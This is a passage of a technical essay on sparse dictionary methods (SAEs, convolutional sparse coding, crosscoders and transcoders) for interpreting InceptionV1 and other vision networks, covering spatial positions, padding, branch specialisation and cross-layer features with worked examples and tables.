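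On a plain circle, tiling alone would need at least 26 evenly spaced latents to produce similarities above 0.97. A researcher could check whether the mixed3b pairs are tiles or duplicates by rotating a drawn curve, or by retraining with the penalty that Choi and colleagues use against similar directions. The penalty applies only to latents that fire on the same activation, so it should remove duplicates that fire together and leave most tiles for different orientations in place.

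A proper width sweep on a spatial layer of a convolutional network is hard to find. *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) comes closest. It trained dictionaries on networks that outline tumours in brain scans, compared expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32, and chose 16. The smallest dictionaries had broader latents that were harder to interpret, and the largest had more splitting and a much higher share of dead latents. However, the paper studied both U-Net, a convolutional network, and SegFormer, a transformer, and does not specify which one the sweep used. It also gives no count of splits, and several of its latents for the same tumour type differ in size or location, which could be tiling rather than splitting.

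In one comparison by Fel and colleagues on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, TopK directions aligned no better with the classifier's class directions at about 32,000 latents than at 512. The wider dictionary may have captured many features that do not correspond to single classes, so this result does not show that the extra latents were useless.

A stronger sparsity penalty can rearrange a dictionary even when its width stays the same. Gorton's double-curve latent shrank under a stronger L1 penalty, which is consistent with the suspicion that the latent was a mistake, but the penalty would also shrink a latent for a genuine shared feature. Suppose each curve activates its own direction and one that both curves share. With separate latents for these directions, the coefficients for each curve add up to 2, while a single latent for their sum has a coefficient of only 1.41. As in the boundary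 example, a stronger penalty therefore favours the combined latents whether or not the network uses the shared direction.

For a width sweep on mixed3b, this is a further reason to hold L0 constant instead of λ.

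## Patterns that span several spatial positions

A dog in a photograph can cover half of a feature map, and even a short curve usually crosses several positions, but a standard dictionary encodes each position separately. How much of the pattern this misses depends on how much of it each position's vector already contains, and on how a researcher interprets the resulting map of latents.

### Sparse autoencoders as 1×1 convolutions

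On a feature map, an SAE's encoder and decoder each act as a 1×1 convolution, which applies a single weight matrix to the vector at every position and uses nothing from neighbouring positions. Bozoukov's dictionary for mixed4a, for example, is equivalent to a 1×1 convolution with 8,192 filters, a TopK step at each position and a second 1×1 convolution back to 512 channels.

The limit on active latents also applies separately to each position. With k = 32, a 14 by 14 grid has 196 × 32 = 6,272 active coefficients per image. If a dog covers half of the grid, about 3,100 of them are used to represent the dog, and many repeat information from neighboring positions.

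Training doesn't link the positions either. Gorton shuffled the sampled activations before training, so a vector rarely shared a batch with its neighbours on the grid. Training an ordinary SAE on whole feature maps wouldn't link them, because its loss is a sum over positions. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* proves that rearranging the positions, together with their codes, leaves the loss unchanged.

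*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about language models in terms of probability. A sparsity penalty summed over tokens amounts to a prior that the codes of different tokens are independent. The learned codes can still be dependent, because neighbouring vectors are similar and an accurate dictionary will often give them similar latents. But when two codes reconstruct a vector about equally well, the loss does not reward similarity to the neighbours' codes.

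### The same latents in two arrangements

Olah and colleagues describe a car neuron in mixed4c that responds to windows above wheels. A 2 by 2 grid with two channels can illustrate how a position-wise dictionary handles such a pattern. The dictionary has a window latent along the first channel and a wheel latent along the second. One image shows a car, and a second image shows the same car upside down.

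| | Upright car | Upside-down car |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | window, window | wheel, wheel |
| Bottom row | wheel, wheel | window, window |
| Active latents in total | 2 window, 2 wheel | 2 window, 2 wheel |
| Output of the next filter | 4 | 0 |

Every active coefficient is 1, and both reconstructions are perfect, so the two images have the same L0 and the same loss. The filter in the last row has weights (1, −1) at the two top positions and (−1, 1) at the two bottom positions. The upright car gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the upside-down car gives −4, which the ReLU sets to 0. No latent represents windows above wheels, although the next layer responds to this arrangement.

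Researchers often reduce a latent's map to one number per image. For instance, they rank images by the latent's highest activation or record which latents occur in the same image. The two cars look identical in either summary.

### What the map of codes keeps

The same example also supports the opposite view, that the map of codes preserves the arrangement and only the summary loses it. If a researcher passes the reconstructed grid to the next filter, the outputs are still 4 and 0.

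The weights between the layers encode the arrangement. For a latent with decoder direction d and a filter with weights w at a given offset, the product w · d measures how strongly the latent excites the filter from that offset. In the example, the window latent has a product of 1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row, and the signs are reversed for the wheel latent. These four products per latent specify windows above wheels without a latent for the combination.

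Each vector also summarises a receptive field much larger than its own cell, so it can encode how the parts of a small object are arranged. Single vectors in later layers can encode larger arrangements, as with the car neuron, so a dictionary for a later layer can have a latent for the whole pattern.

This reply assumes that the map contains the parts, which it may not. A faint edge that crosses ten positions may be too weak to enter the top k at any of them, so its latent does not fire at any position. Pooling all ten positions would give much stronger evidence for the edge, because independent noise partly cancels. In this case, a position-wise dictionary loses information that a wider view could recover.

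Similarity between neighbouring activations can't show how common such losses are. On the vision transformer DINOv2, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* found that a patch's true neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image. In mixed3b, such a result is almost inevitable because neighbouring receptive fields overlap so much. It would show that the position-wise codes repeat information, but they could still be complete.

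A more informative test would try to predict the reconstruction error at one position from the codes of its neighbours, after accounting for the position's own code. If this worked on new images, the neighbours' codes would contain information that could have improved the reconstruction but was left out. A second test would compare a position-wise dictionary with one whose latents span several positions, at the same description length, by inserting each dictionary's reconstructions into the network. If the multi-position dictionary gave a lower classification loss, the result would favour latents for whole arrangements. Equal losses would favour the reply, at least for the layer tested.

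### Shifts smaller than the stride

Neighbouring positions in mixed3b are 8 input pixels apart. If a photograph shifts by 8 pixels, its feature map shifts by one cell, apart from effects at the borders, and a position-wise code shifts with it. If the photograph shifts by 4 pixels, no cell covers a patch of the photograph that any cell covered before, so the activation vectors themselves change.

Suppose a latent for a vertical edge has a value of 1 when the edge lies at the centre of a cell, and the value falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 8 pixels. Other latents are active too, so the latent's value must be at least 0.6 to enter the top k.

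| Shift of the edge | Value at cell A | Value at cell B | Where the latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1 | 0 | A |
| 2 pixels | 0.75 | 0.25 | A |
| 4 pixels | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nowhere |
| 6 pixels | 0.25 | 0.75 | B |
| 8 pixels | 0 | 1 | B |

The two values always add up to 1 before the TopK step, but after it, the edge vanishes halfway between the cells. The stride causes the change in the activations, and the selection of latents makes that gradual change abrupt.

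A wider dictionary might learn separate latents for edges at different offsets within a cell. That would prevent the gap, but it would divide a continuous property among separate latents, as SAEs do with curve orientation. Gorton's group crosscoder could organise these latents if it used shifts of 0 to 7 pixels in each direction instead of rotations and reflections. It would need 64 versions of each image, twice as many as the original.

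### Absolute position

Activations in a convolutional network can carry information about where in the picture they come from, even though each layer uses the same weights at every position. The zeros that pad the borders of each feature map change the activations near the border, and later layers spread this effect inwards. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) conclude that zero padding drives convolutional networks to encode absolute position and that a lack of padding prevents it.

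Some tasks seem to depend on position information. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) compared VGG networks trained with and without padding. The networks without padding did much worse at finding the most noticeable object in a picture and at labelling every pixel. Removing padding also changes how the network processes content near the edges, so the loss of position information may not explain the whole drop. The paper suggests that networks trained on these two tasks learn more about position than classifiers do, so the results may not apply to InceptionV1, which is a classifier.

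Padding can affect a large part of InceptionV1's feature maps. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, the receptive field extends 45 pixels to each side, so it includes padding for positions in the outer five or six rings of the 28 by 28 grid, roughly 60 to 67% of the total. By mixed4b, the widest receptive field is 235 pixels across, more than the 224 pixels of the image, so it includes some padding at every position. The effect on the central positions may be faint, since the middle of the receptive field has most of the influence on an activation.

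Average pooling can preserve information about position. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that networks encode position partly in which channels are active. If one channel responds mainly on the left and another on the right, their averages still show where the activity was.

A dictionary shared by all positions can represent information about position only in its latents. It might use a few latents for location alone, or it might divide a content latent into versions for different parts of the frame, such as animals on the left and animals on the right. Another option, which uses no latents, is to subtract from each vector the average activation at its position. For mixed3b this requires storing 784 × 480 = 376,320 numbers, about a fifth as many as in the decoder of a dictionary with an expansion factor of 8. But the subtraction removes only the part of the position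 signal that is the same for every image, and it also removes regularities in how photographs are framed, such as sky at the top.

Without padding, a network would produce the same vector at every position of a blank grey image, so any differences within InceptionV1's feature map for such an image must come from the padding. Encoding that map with an existing dictionary would show which latents respond to the padding.

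### Encoders that take in the neighbours

A direct remedy is to widen the encoder's window. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a K×K convolution as the encoder. A TopK step then selects the latents at each position, and a decoder shared by all positions reconstructs each vector from the latents selected at its position. With K = 1, this is a standard SAE. They call the design a transcoder but describe it as a variant of the SAE.

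They trained the dictionary on a million ImageNet images, using a middle layer of a convolutional network from the DINOv3 family. They call the network ResNeXt Large, although the layer's 768 channels on a 16 by 16 grid would fit ConvNeXt-Large. The dictionary used 64 active latents per position, and they stopped training when it explained 85% of the variance. The settings do not include K.

They measured the gain over neurons. For each of 100 latents and 100 neurons, they steered an image generator to produce four pictures meant to activate that unit strongly. GPT-5.4 then rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the pictures shared a concept. The latents averaged 2.90 and the neurons 2.24, and 74% of the latents scored above 2.5, compared with 28% of the neurons. The test did not include an ordinary SAE, which has a 1×1 encoder, so one might have achieved the same gain. Most of the paper's other results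 compare ways of generating the pictures.

A wider encoder alone would probably help little, because a position's own vector already contains everything needed to reconstruct it. A reconstruction loss therefore only weakly trains the encoder to use neighbouring positions, though they can help distinguish between two codes that fit about equally well. The decoder still reconstructs one position at a time, so a dog that covers a hundred positions still needs active latents at all of them.

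*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* proposes the Spatial-SAE, which creates a stronger incentive by hiding a patch's own activation from part of the encoder. One group of latents has to describe the patch using only its neighbours, up to two steps away on the grid. A second group then encodes what remains, using the patch's own activation. The loss penalises differences between neighbouring codes in the first group and favours contrast in the second. This is meant to prevent gaps in a latent's map, such as a grass latent being inactive at some positions in the middle of a lawn.

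The paper tested this on DINOv2 with labelled scenes. For each kind of object or surface, it took the best single latent and compared its F1 score with that of a trained linear classifier, so 100% would mean equally good detection. These are the results for TopK:

| Active latents | Standard SAE: R² | Standard SAE: relative F1 | Spatial-SAE: R² | Spatial-SAE: relative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 45.1% | 67.0% |
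| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 91.2% | 48.0% | 69.1% | 57.3% |

At the same L0, the Spatial-SAE detects labelled regions better than a standard SAE but reconstructs activations much worse. With 256 active latents, it has about the same R² and F1 as a standard SAE with 16. However, the standard SAE did not reach an F1 of 65% at any L0, so its better reconstruction doesn't fully explain its lower F1. F1 also suits the Spatial-SAE, because a latent that fills a labelled region gets a high score.

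Most of the extra error is in fine detail. The standard SAE's R² was higher by 0.11 for activity that varies slowly across the grid and by 0.37 for activity that changes sharply between patches. In an early layer like mixed3b, those sharp changes include edges and curves, which are much of what the layer represents. A penalty on differences between neighbours could even raise the loss for a correct description of a bending curve, because different orientation latents should be active along its length.

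### Convolutional sparse coding

To represent a pattern across positions as one latent, the decoder has to span several positions too. Convolutional sparse coding, which researchers developed for images and other signals, does this. *Tensor Completion via Convolutional Sparse Coding Regularization* (2020) gives the usual objective, which in the notation used here is

minimise ½‖X − Σᵢ dᵢ ∗ zᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖₁

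X is the whole image or feature map, and zᵢ is a map with one coefficient per position for latent i. The filter dᵢ covers an r by r window and, on a feature map, has a full vector at each position in the window. The convolution ∗ places a copy of the filter, scaled by the coefficient, at every position where zᵢ is not zero, and adds the copies where they overlap. When r = 1, each filter is a single direction, and the objective is that of an ordinary sparse dictionary with an L1 penalty.

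In the car example, one 2 by 2 filter can hold the window direction in its top row and the wheel direction in its bottom row. A single coefficient then reconstructs the upright car, which previously needed four. The upside-down car needs a different filter or several smaller ones, so the two images no longer have the same latents.

A convolutional latent saves more bits on larger patterns. Choosing one of 8,192 latents takes 13 bits, so describing an object at nine positions with one latent each takes 117 bits. One convolutional latent takes 13 bits plus 7.6 for its place on a 14 by 14 grid, or about 21. This assumes that the dictionary has a filter of the right shape. A longer car, or one seen at an angle, may need another filter, and the dictionary could end up with separate filters for many sizes and viewpoints. Shifts smaller than a cell also remain a problem, because the filters move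 in whole cells.

Filters that span several positions also make the dictionary larger. With 3,840 latents on mixed3b, ordinary decoder directions require 1.8 million parameters, while 5 by 5 filters require 46 million. The coefficients are also harder to find because overlapping filters affect one another, so a solver has to compute them jointly across the whole map. In *Online Convolutional Sparse Coding with Sample-Dependent Dictionary*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) describe existing methods as limited in scalability. They build each filter from a small set of shared base filters to save time and memory. *Supervised Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2018) adds a mask to the objective to handle the borders, where filters extend past the edge.

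An autoencoder avoids the search here too. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) uses an encoder with several convolutional layers, typically of 5×5 filters, and a decoder with a single linear layer of larger filters, such as 11×11. Without a constraint on the codes, such autoencoders learned filters with a single non-zero point, which just copy the input. Sparsity within each feature map prevents this. The equivalent failure on a classifier's activations would be a convolutional dictionary that describes one position at a time.

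Researchers have applied convolutional sparse coding to feature maps. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes a model by Zeiler and colleagues that encodes the maps of one layer, pools the result and passes it to the next. The sparse codes make up the layers of that network, so the model does not decompose the activations of a separately trained one. No one seems to have published a comparison of convolutional and position-wise dictionaries on the feature maps of a trained classifier.

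### Neighbouring tokens in language models

Dictionaries for language models also ignore neighbours, and some researchers have tried to address this by changing the loss. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) reserves 20% of the latents for content that should persist from one token to the next, such as the topic of a passage. A contrastive loss trains these latents to have similar values on adjacent tokens and different values on tokens from other texts. Without the second requirement, a constant code would satisfy the loss. The encoder still receives one token at a time, so its equivalent for images is still a 1×1 convolution.

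On Gemma 2 2B, the temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, the same as a Matryoshka SAE. The researchers also measured the largest jump in each latent between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation. The jumps were smaller in the temporal SAE's persistent latents than in the corresponding group of the Matryoshka SAE (0.10 against 0.15). But they were larger in its remaining latents (0.15 against 0.12), and over all latents the two SAEs hardly differed. The loss seems to sort lasting and local content into separate groups more than it makes the whole code smoother.

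In a smaller model, replacing the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on differences between adjacent codes made the persistent latents less smooth and worse at predicting the topic. The Spatial-SAE also uses this kind of penalty, so a contrastive version would be worth trying on feature maps.

Lubana and colleagues change the encoder as well, predicting part of each activation from earlier tokens and using a sparse code for the rest. This split is similar to the Spatial-SAE's two groups of latents. On web text their method explained 79% of the variance, compared with 78% for TopK, so using context did not reduce accuracy there, whereas it did on DINOv2. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because the sparsity penalty applies only to the unpredicted part. The Spatial-SAE limits the number of active latents in both groups, which may explain some of its larger error.

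## Features spread across branches and layers

A dictionary can only describe the channels it receives. If a feature uses channels in two branches of an inception block and the dictionary covers only one branch, the decomposition misses the rest of the feature. The same problem arises for features spread across layers, because a standard dictionary decomposes one layer at a time.

### Branches that specialise

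The branches of an inception block tend to detect different things. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) found all 30 curve-related neurons of mixed3b in its 5×5 branch, which has only 96 of the 480 channels. If neurons fell into branches at random, the probability of this would be below 1 in 10²⁰. In mixed3a, the 5×5 branch holds all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white. Filter size alone can't explain this, because the two layers contain similar features at the same scale, yet their 5×5 branches specialise in different ones.

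Gorton assumed that each feature would also sit in the branch whose filter size suited it best. The first dictionaries therefore covered only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, which also saved compute. A later dictionary on all of mixed3b contradicted the assumption. Its most specialised latent had about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, some latents had almost none there, and many seemed to be spread over several branches. Gorton calls this cross-branch superposition. Curve latents were among the most concentrated, as expected from the neurons. In preliminary dictionaries for later layers, mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b, while most latents in mixed5b were more spread out.

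### How to read a branch share

The share compares the part of a latent's direction that lies in one branch with the whole direction:

branch share = ‖d⁺ in the branch‖ / ‖d⁺‖

Here d⁺ is the direction d with its negative entries set to zero. Gorton doesn't specify the norm, and a branch's share depends on which one is used. Suppose a latent has a weight of 0.8 on one channel in the 5×5 branch and 0.6 on one channel elsewhere. The 5×5 branch's share is 80% if the norm is the Euclidean length, 64% if it is the squared length and 57% if it is the sum of the weights.

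The share of a latent with no preference for any branch changes too. If all its weights are equal, its share by sum or squared length is simply the branch's share of the channels, while its share by length is the square root of that. The channel counts that Szegedy and colleagues give for InceptionV1 lead to these values:

| Layer | Channels in the 5×5 branch | Even share by sum or squared length | Even share by length |
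|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | 96 of 480 | 20% | 45% |
| mixed4a | 48 of 512 | 9% | 31% |
| mixed4b and mixed4c | 64 of 512 | 13% | 35% |
| mixed4d | 64 of 528 | 12% | 35% |
| mixed4e | 128 of 832 | 15% | 39% |
| mixed5b | 128 of 1,024 | 13% | 35% |

An 80% share in mixed3b is well above the even share on all of these measures, but a 40% share in mixed4c is three times the even share on one measure and barely above it on another.

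Leaving out negative weights can also make a latent look more local than it is. A latent with a weight of 0.8 in the 5×5 branch and −0.6 in the 3×3 branch would get a share of 100%. InceptionV1's activations are never negative, but a latent's negative weights can still cancel what other latents add to a channel.

### What a single-branch dictionary misses

A dictionary trained on one branch misses features with almost no weight in that branch. It also can't distinguish features that differ only outside the branch. Suppose the first of three channels belongs to the 5×5 branch, and two features have directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). A dictionary trained on the 5×5 branch receives a 1 for either feature, so it can learn only one latent for both, and its reconstruction error would be zero. Across all three channels, the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a dictionary can separate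 them.

Gorton says that the joint dictionary does not invalidate the latents from the single-branch dictionaries. This seems right for latents that respond to one recognisable thing, but it is less clear for ambiguous ones such as the double-curve latent. The dictionaries with that latent covered only the 5×5 branch. The two curves may differ in the other 384 channels, in which case the latent might disappear from a joint dictionary even with the same L1 penalty. Gorton doesn't report whether it does.

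A latent that spans several branches may merge separate local features rather than represent a single feature of the network. If a colour in the 1×1 branch often occurs with a shape in the 5×5 branch, a sparsity penalty favours one latent for the pair. A researcher could test for this with images that show the shape in a different colour. If the latent's 5×5 channels stay active on those images but its 1×1 channels do not, the dictionary has probably merged two features.

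### Later layers

Bozoukov trained the dictionaries for mixed4a to mixed4e on whole layers, so none of them has the single-branch problem. In mixed4a, the latents with most weight in the 5×5 branch respond to complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b and mixed4c, many respond to animals facing left or right, or to animals on one side of the picture. In mixed4d and mixed4e, they are more often specific to a species. Colour latents in mixed4d tend to have more weight in the 1×1 branch.

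Bozoukov presents a selection of latents with plots of their branch shares, and doesn't claim a full taxonomy. The threshold for calling a latent specialised is low. One latent in mixed4c counts as specialised with about 40% of its norm in the 5×5 branch, and the animal-part latents in mixed4d mostly have shares between 40% and 60%. If the norm is Euclidean, some of these latents are spread almost evenly across the branches.

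Bozoukov also argues that branches with the same filter size specialise in similar ways from layer to layer, and explains this by extending Voss and colleagues' idea of a feedback loop within a branch. In that loop, the first step learns simple features that the second step uses, and the second step increasingly learns features that can be built from them. This is plausible within a branch, where the second step receives only the first step's output, but less convincing between layers, because every branch of mixed4c receives the outputs of all four branches of mixed4b. If the similarity holds up, it may have more to do with filter size.

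To connect latents in successive layers, Bozoukov ablates the activation vector most related to a latent, finds the vector in the next layer that changes most, and looks for the latent with the most similar direction. One chain runs from latents for animals facing left and right in mixed4b, through a latent for animal faces in mixed4c, to latents for white fur and dog legs in mixed4d. But ablating a whole vector removes every latent active at that position, up to 32 of them, and any of these could have caused the change. Subtracting only the original latent's contribution would better isolate its effect.

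### One feature, many dictionaries

A feature present in five layers needs a latent in each of five separate dictionaries, and nothing in their training marks these latents as the same. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two features that persist through five layers and another that the model computes from them in the third and fourth of those layers. Separate dictionaries use 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents to describe these features, although three would be enough, and most of the links between the 13 latents only represent a feature causing itself.

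Several layers can also each build part of a feature. This is easy in transformers because every layer adds its output to a running total, so two layers can act almost like parallel branches. Lindsey and colleagues point out that training one dictionary on several layers therefore addresses the problem in the same way as training one on all the branches of a block.

Their crosscoder computes one list of coefficients from all the layers and reconstructs each layer from it. If x_l is the activation vector at layer l, then

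z = ReLU(Σ_l W_l x_l + c)

x̂_l = D_l z + b_l

and the loss, with λ for the strength of the penalty, is

Σ_l ‖x_l − x̂_l‖² + λ Σ_i z_i Σ_l ‖d_{i,l}‖

where d_{i,l} is the direction of latent i at layer l. The penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's directions. A latent with a coefficient of 1 and a direction of length 1 in four layers costs 4λ, the same as four latents in four separate dictionaries, so merging them saves width but not penalty. If the penalty used the length of the four directions joined end to end, the shared latent would cost only 2λ, and the crosscoder would have a reason to share latents more widely. Lindsey and colleagues preferred the sum because it keeps the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs and suits the search for layer-specific features.

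Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder trained on all layers of an 18-layer language model with 18 separate SAEs, one per layer. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers share a good deal of structure. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss. Most of its latents were strongest in one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually, and their directions drifted from layer to layer. The gradual growth could mean that several layers build a feature together, or that later layers amplify what an earlier one produced. They present all these results as preliminary.

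A crosscoder doesn't have to find shared features. *fmxcoders* (2026) notes that a latent can depend on a single layer without making reconstruction worse. To counter this, its method randomly hides layers from the encoder during training but still requires the crosscoder to reconstruct them.

### Transcoders

A transcoder describes the step between two activations instead of the activations themselves. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, apply it to the MLP sublayers of language models, small networks that process each token separately. The equations are those of an SAE with a ReLU, but the loss compares the result with the sublayer's output:

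‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

With an SAE before the MLP and another after it, the influence of one latent on another depends on which of the MLP's neurons happen to be active, so it can differ for every input. Transcoders separate the two parts. If an earlier latent i has the coefficient zᵢ and the direction dᵢ, and a later latent j has the encoder weights wⱼ, the direct contribution of i to j is

zᵢ (dᵢ · wⱼ)

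The dot product is the same for every input, and only zᵢ changes. This works because later transcoders read directly from the running total.

Transcoder latents seem no harder to interpret than SAE latents. In a blind comparison on the language model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoder latents are easier to interpret. Adding a linear path from input to output also lowered the reconstruction error, possibly because the latents no longer had to approximate the linear part of the sublayer.

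### Lining up positions between layers

In a transformer, each token has one vector at every layer, so it is obvious which vectors a crosscoder should join. The choice is less obvious in a convolutional network, because the grid of positions changes size between some layers. In InceptionV1, mixed3b has 28 by 28 positions with 480 channels, mixed4a has 14 by 14 with 512, and mixed5a has 7 by 7 with 832.

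The number of channels is not a real difficulty, since a crosscoder has separate encoder and decoder weights for each layer. The grid is harder. Each position in mixed4a corresponds to about four in mixed3b, and a researcher has to decide how to combine them:

| What represents mixed3b | Numbers per mixed4a position | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four vectors | 480 | Ignores three quarters of the layer |
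| Their average | 480 | A feature at one position drops to a quarter of its strength |
| All four, joined end to end | 1,920 | May produce a separate latent for each of the four places |
| The output of the network's own max pooling | 480 | Can combine channels from different positions |

The last option, using the pooled map, has an advantage over the others because it contains exactly what later layers receive from mixed3b. InceptionV1 takes the maximum of each channel over 3 by 3 positions before passing the map to mixed4a. The pooled map would not help a researcher who wants to know exactly where a curve was, because pooling discards exact positions.

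The five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e are easier to combine because they all have 14 by 14 positions. Their vectors could be joined directly, giving 2,896 numbers per position. But their receptive fields still differ. The widest grows from 171 pixels in mixed4a to 427 in mixed4e, nearly twice the width of the image. A feature might therefore be active at one position in mixed4a and at nine in mixed4e. A crosscoder has one coefficient per latent at each position, so at the other eight positions a shared latent would be wrong in one of the two layers. The crosscoder would need a second latent for the wider pattern, and would seem to show two features where there may be one.

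Transcoders for convolutional blocks have to take in a window of positions instead of a single vector. To predict one position of mixed4b, a transcoder needs the 5 by 5 positions around it in mixed4a, or 12,800 numbers. With 8,192 latents, its encoder would have about 105 million weights, 240 times the 437,000 parameters that Szegedy and colleagues list for the whole block. The formula for direct contributions would still apply, with 25 dot products for each pair of latents, one for each offset in the window.

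### Networks with and without skip connections

A crosscoder could give a single latent to a feature that persists from mixed4a to mixed4e, because it treats a feature as the same when it fires on the same inputs, whatever its direction in each layer. But InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so a link that skips from mixed4a to mixed4e would not match any direct connection in the network. Lindsey and colleagues mention this risk even for transformers, which do have such connections.

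ResNets are closer to transformers because their skip connections add each block's input to its output, and the grid and the number of channels stay the same within a stage. Voss and colleagues suggest that the blocks can be read partly as parallel branches, and they see the blocks specialise in very deep networks such as ResNet-152. One stage of a deep ResNet is therefore a good place to try a crosscoder. The transcoder formula would be only approximate there, because the original ResNet design applies a ReLU after every addition, which can remove part of what an earlier block contributed.

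No published crosscoder or transcoder seems to have been trained across the layers of a convolutional image network. Gorton's group crosscoder joins transformed copies of one layer. The dictionary that Zhou and colleagues call a transcoder has a convolutional encoder but reconstructs the same layer it takes as input.

For vision transformers, there are already some results. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained transcoders on CLIP whose latents could contribute to their own layer and every later one. With 128 active latents per token and layer, the average R² was between 0.85 and 0.95. They then replaced the MLPs of CLIP ViT-B/32 and measured accuracy on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes:

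| MLPs replaced, for all tokens | Separate transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Last five layers | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| All twelve layers | 70.1% | 68.9% |

Spanning the layers made it possible to measure how much each layer contributes to later ones, but it did not make the replacement more accurate. The class token, which CLIP uses to summarise the image, drew on many layers, while the patch tokens, which represent parts of the image, depended mostly on their own layer.

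A feature map has no class token, and its positions resemble patch tokens. If they also behave like patch tokens, a crosscoder on a convolutional network may find fewer shared features than the language-model results suggest. This is only a guess, because the scores describe what each MLP adds to the residual stream, and a patch token can carry a feature through many layers without any MLP adding it again.
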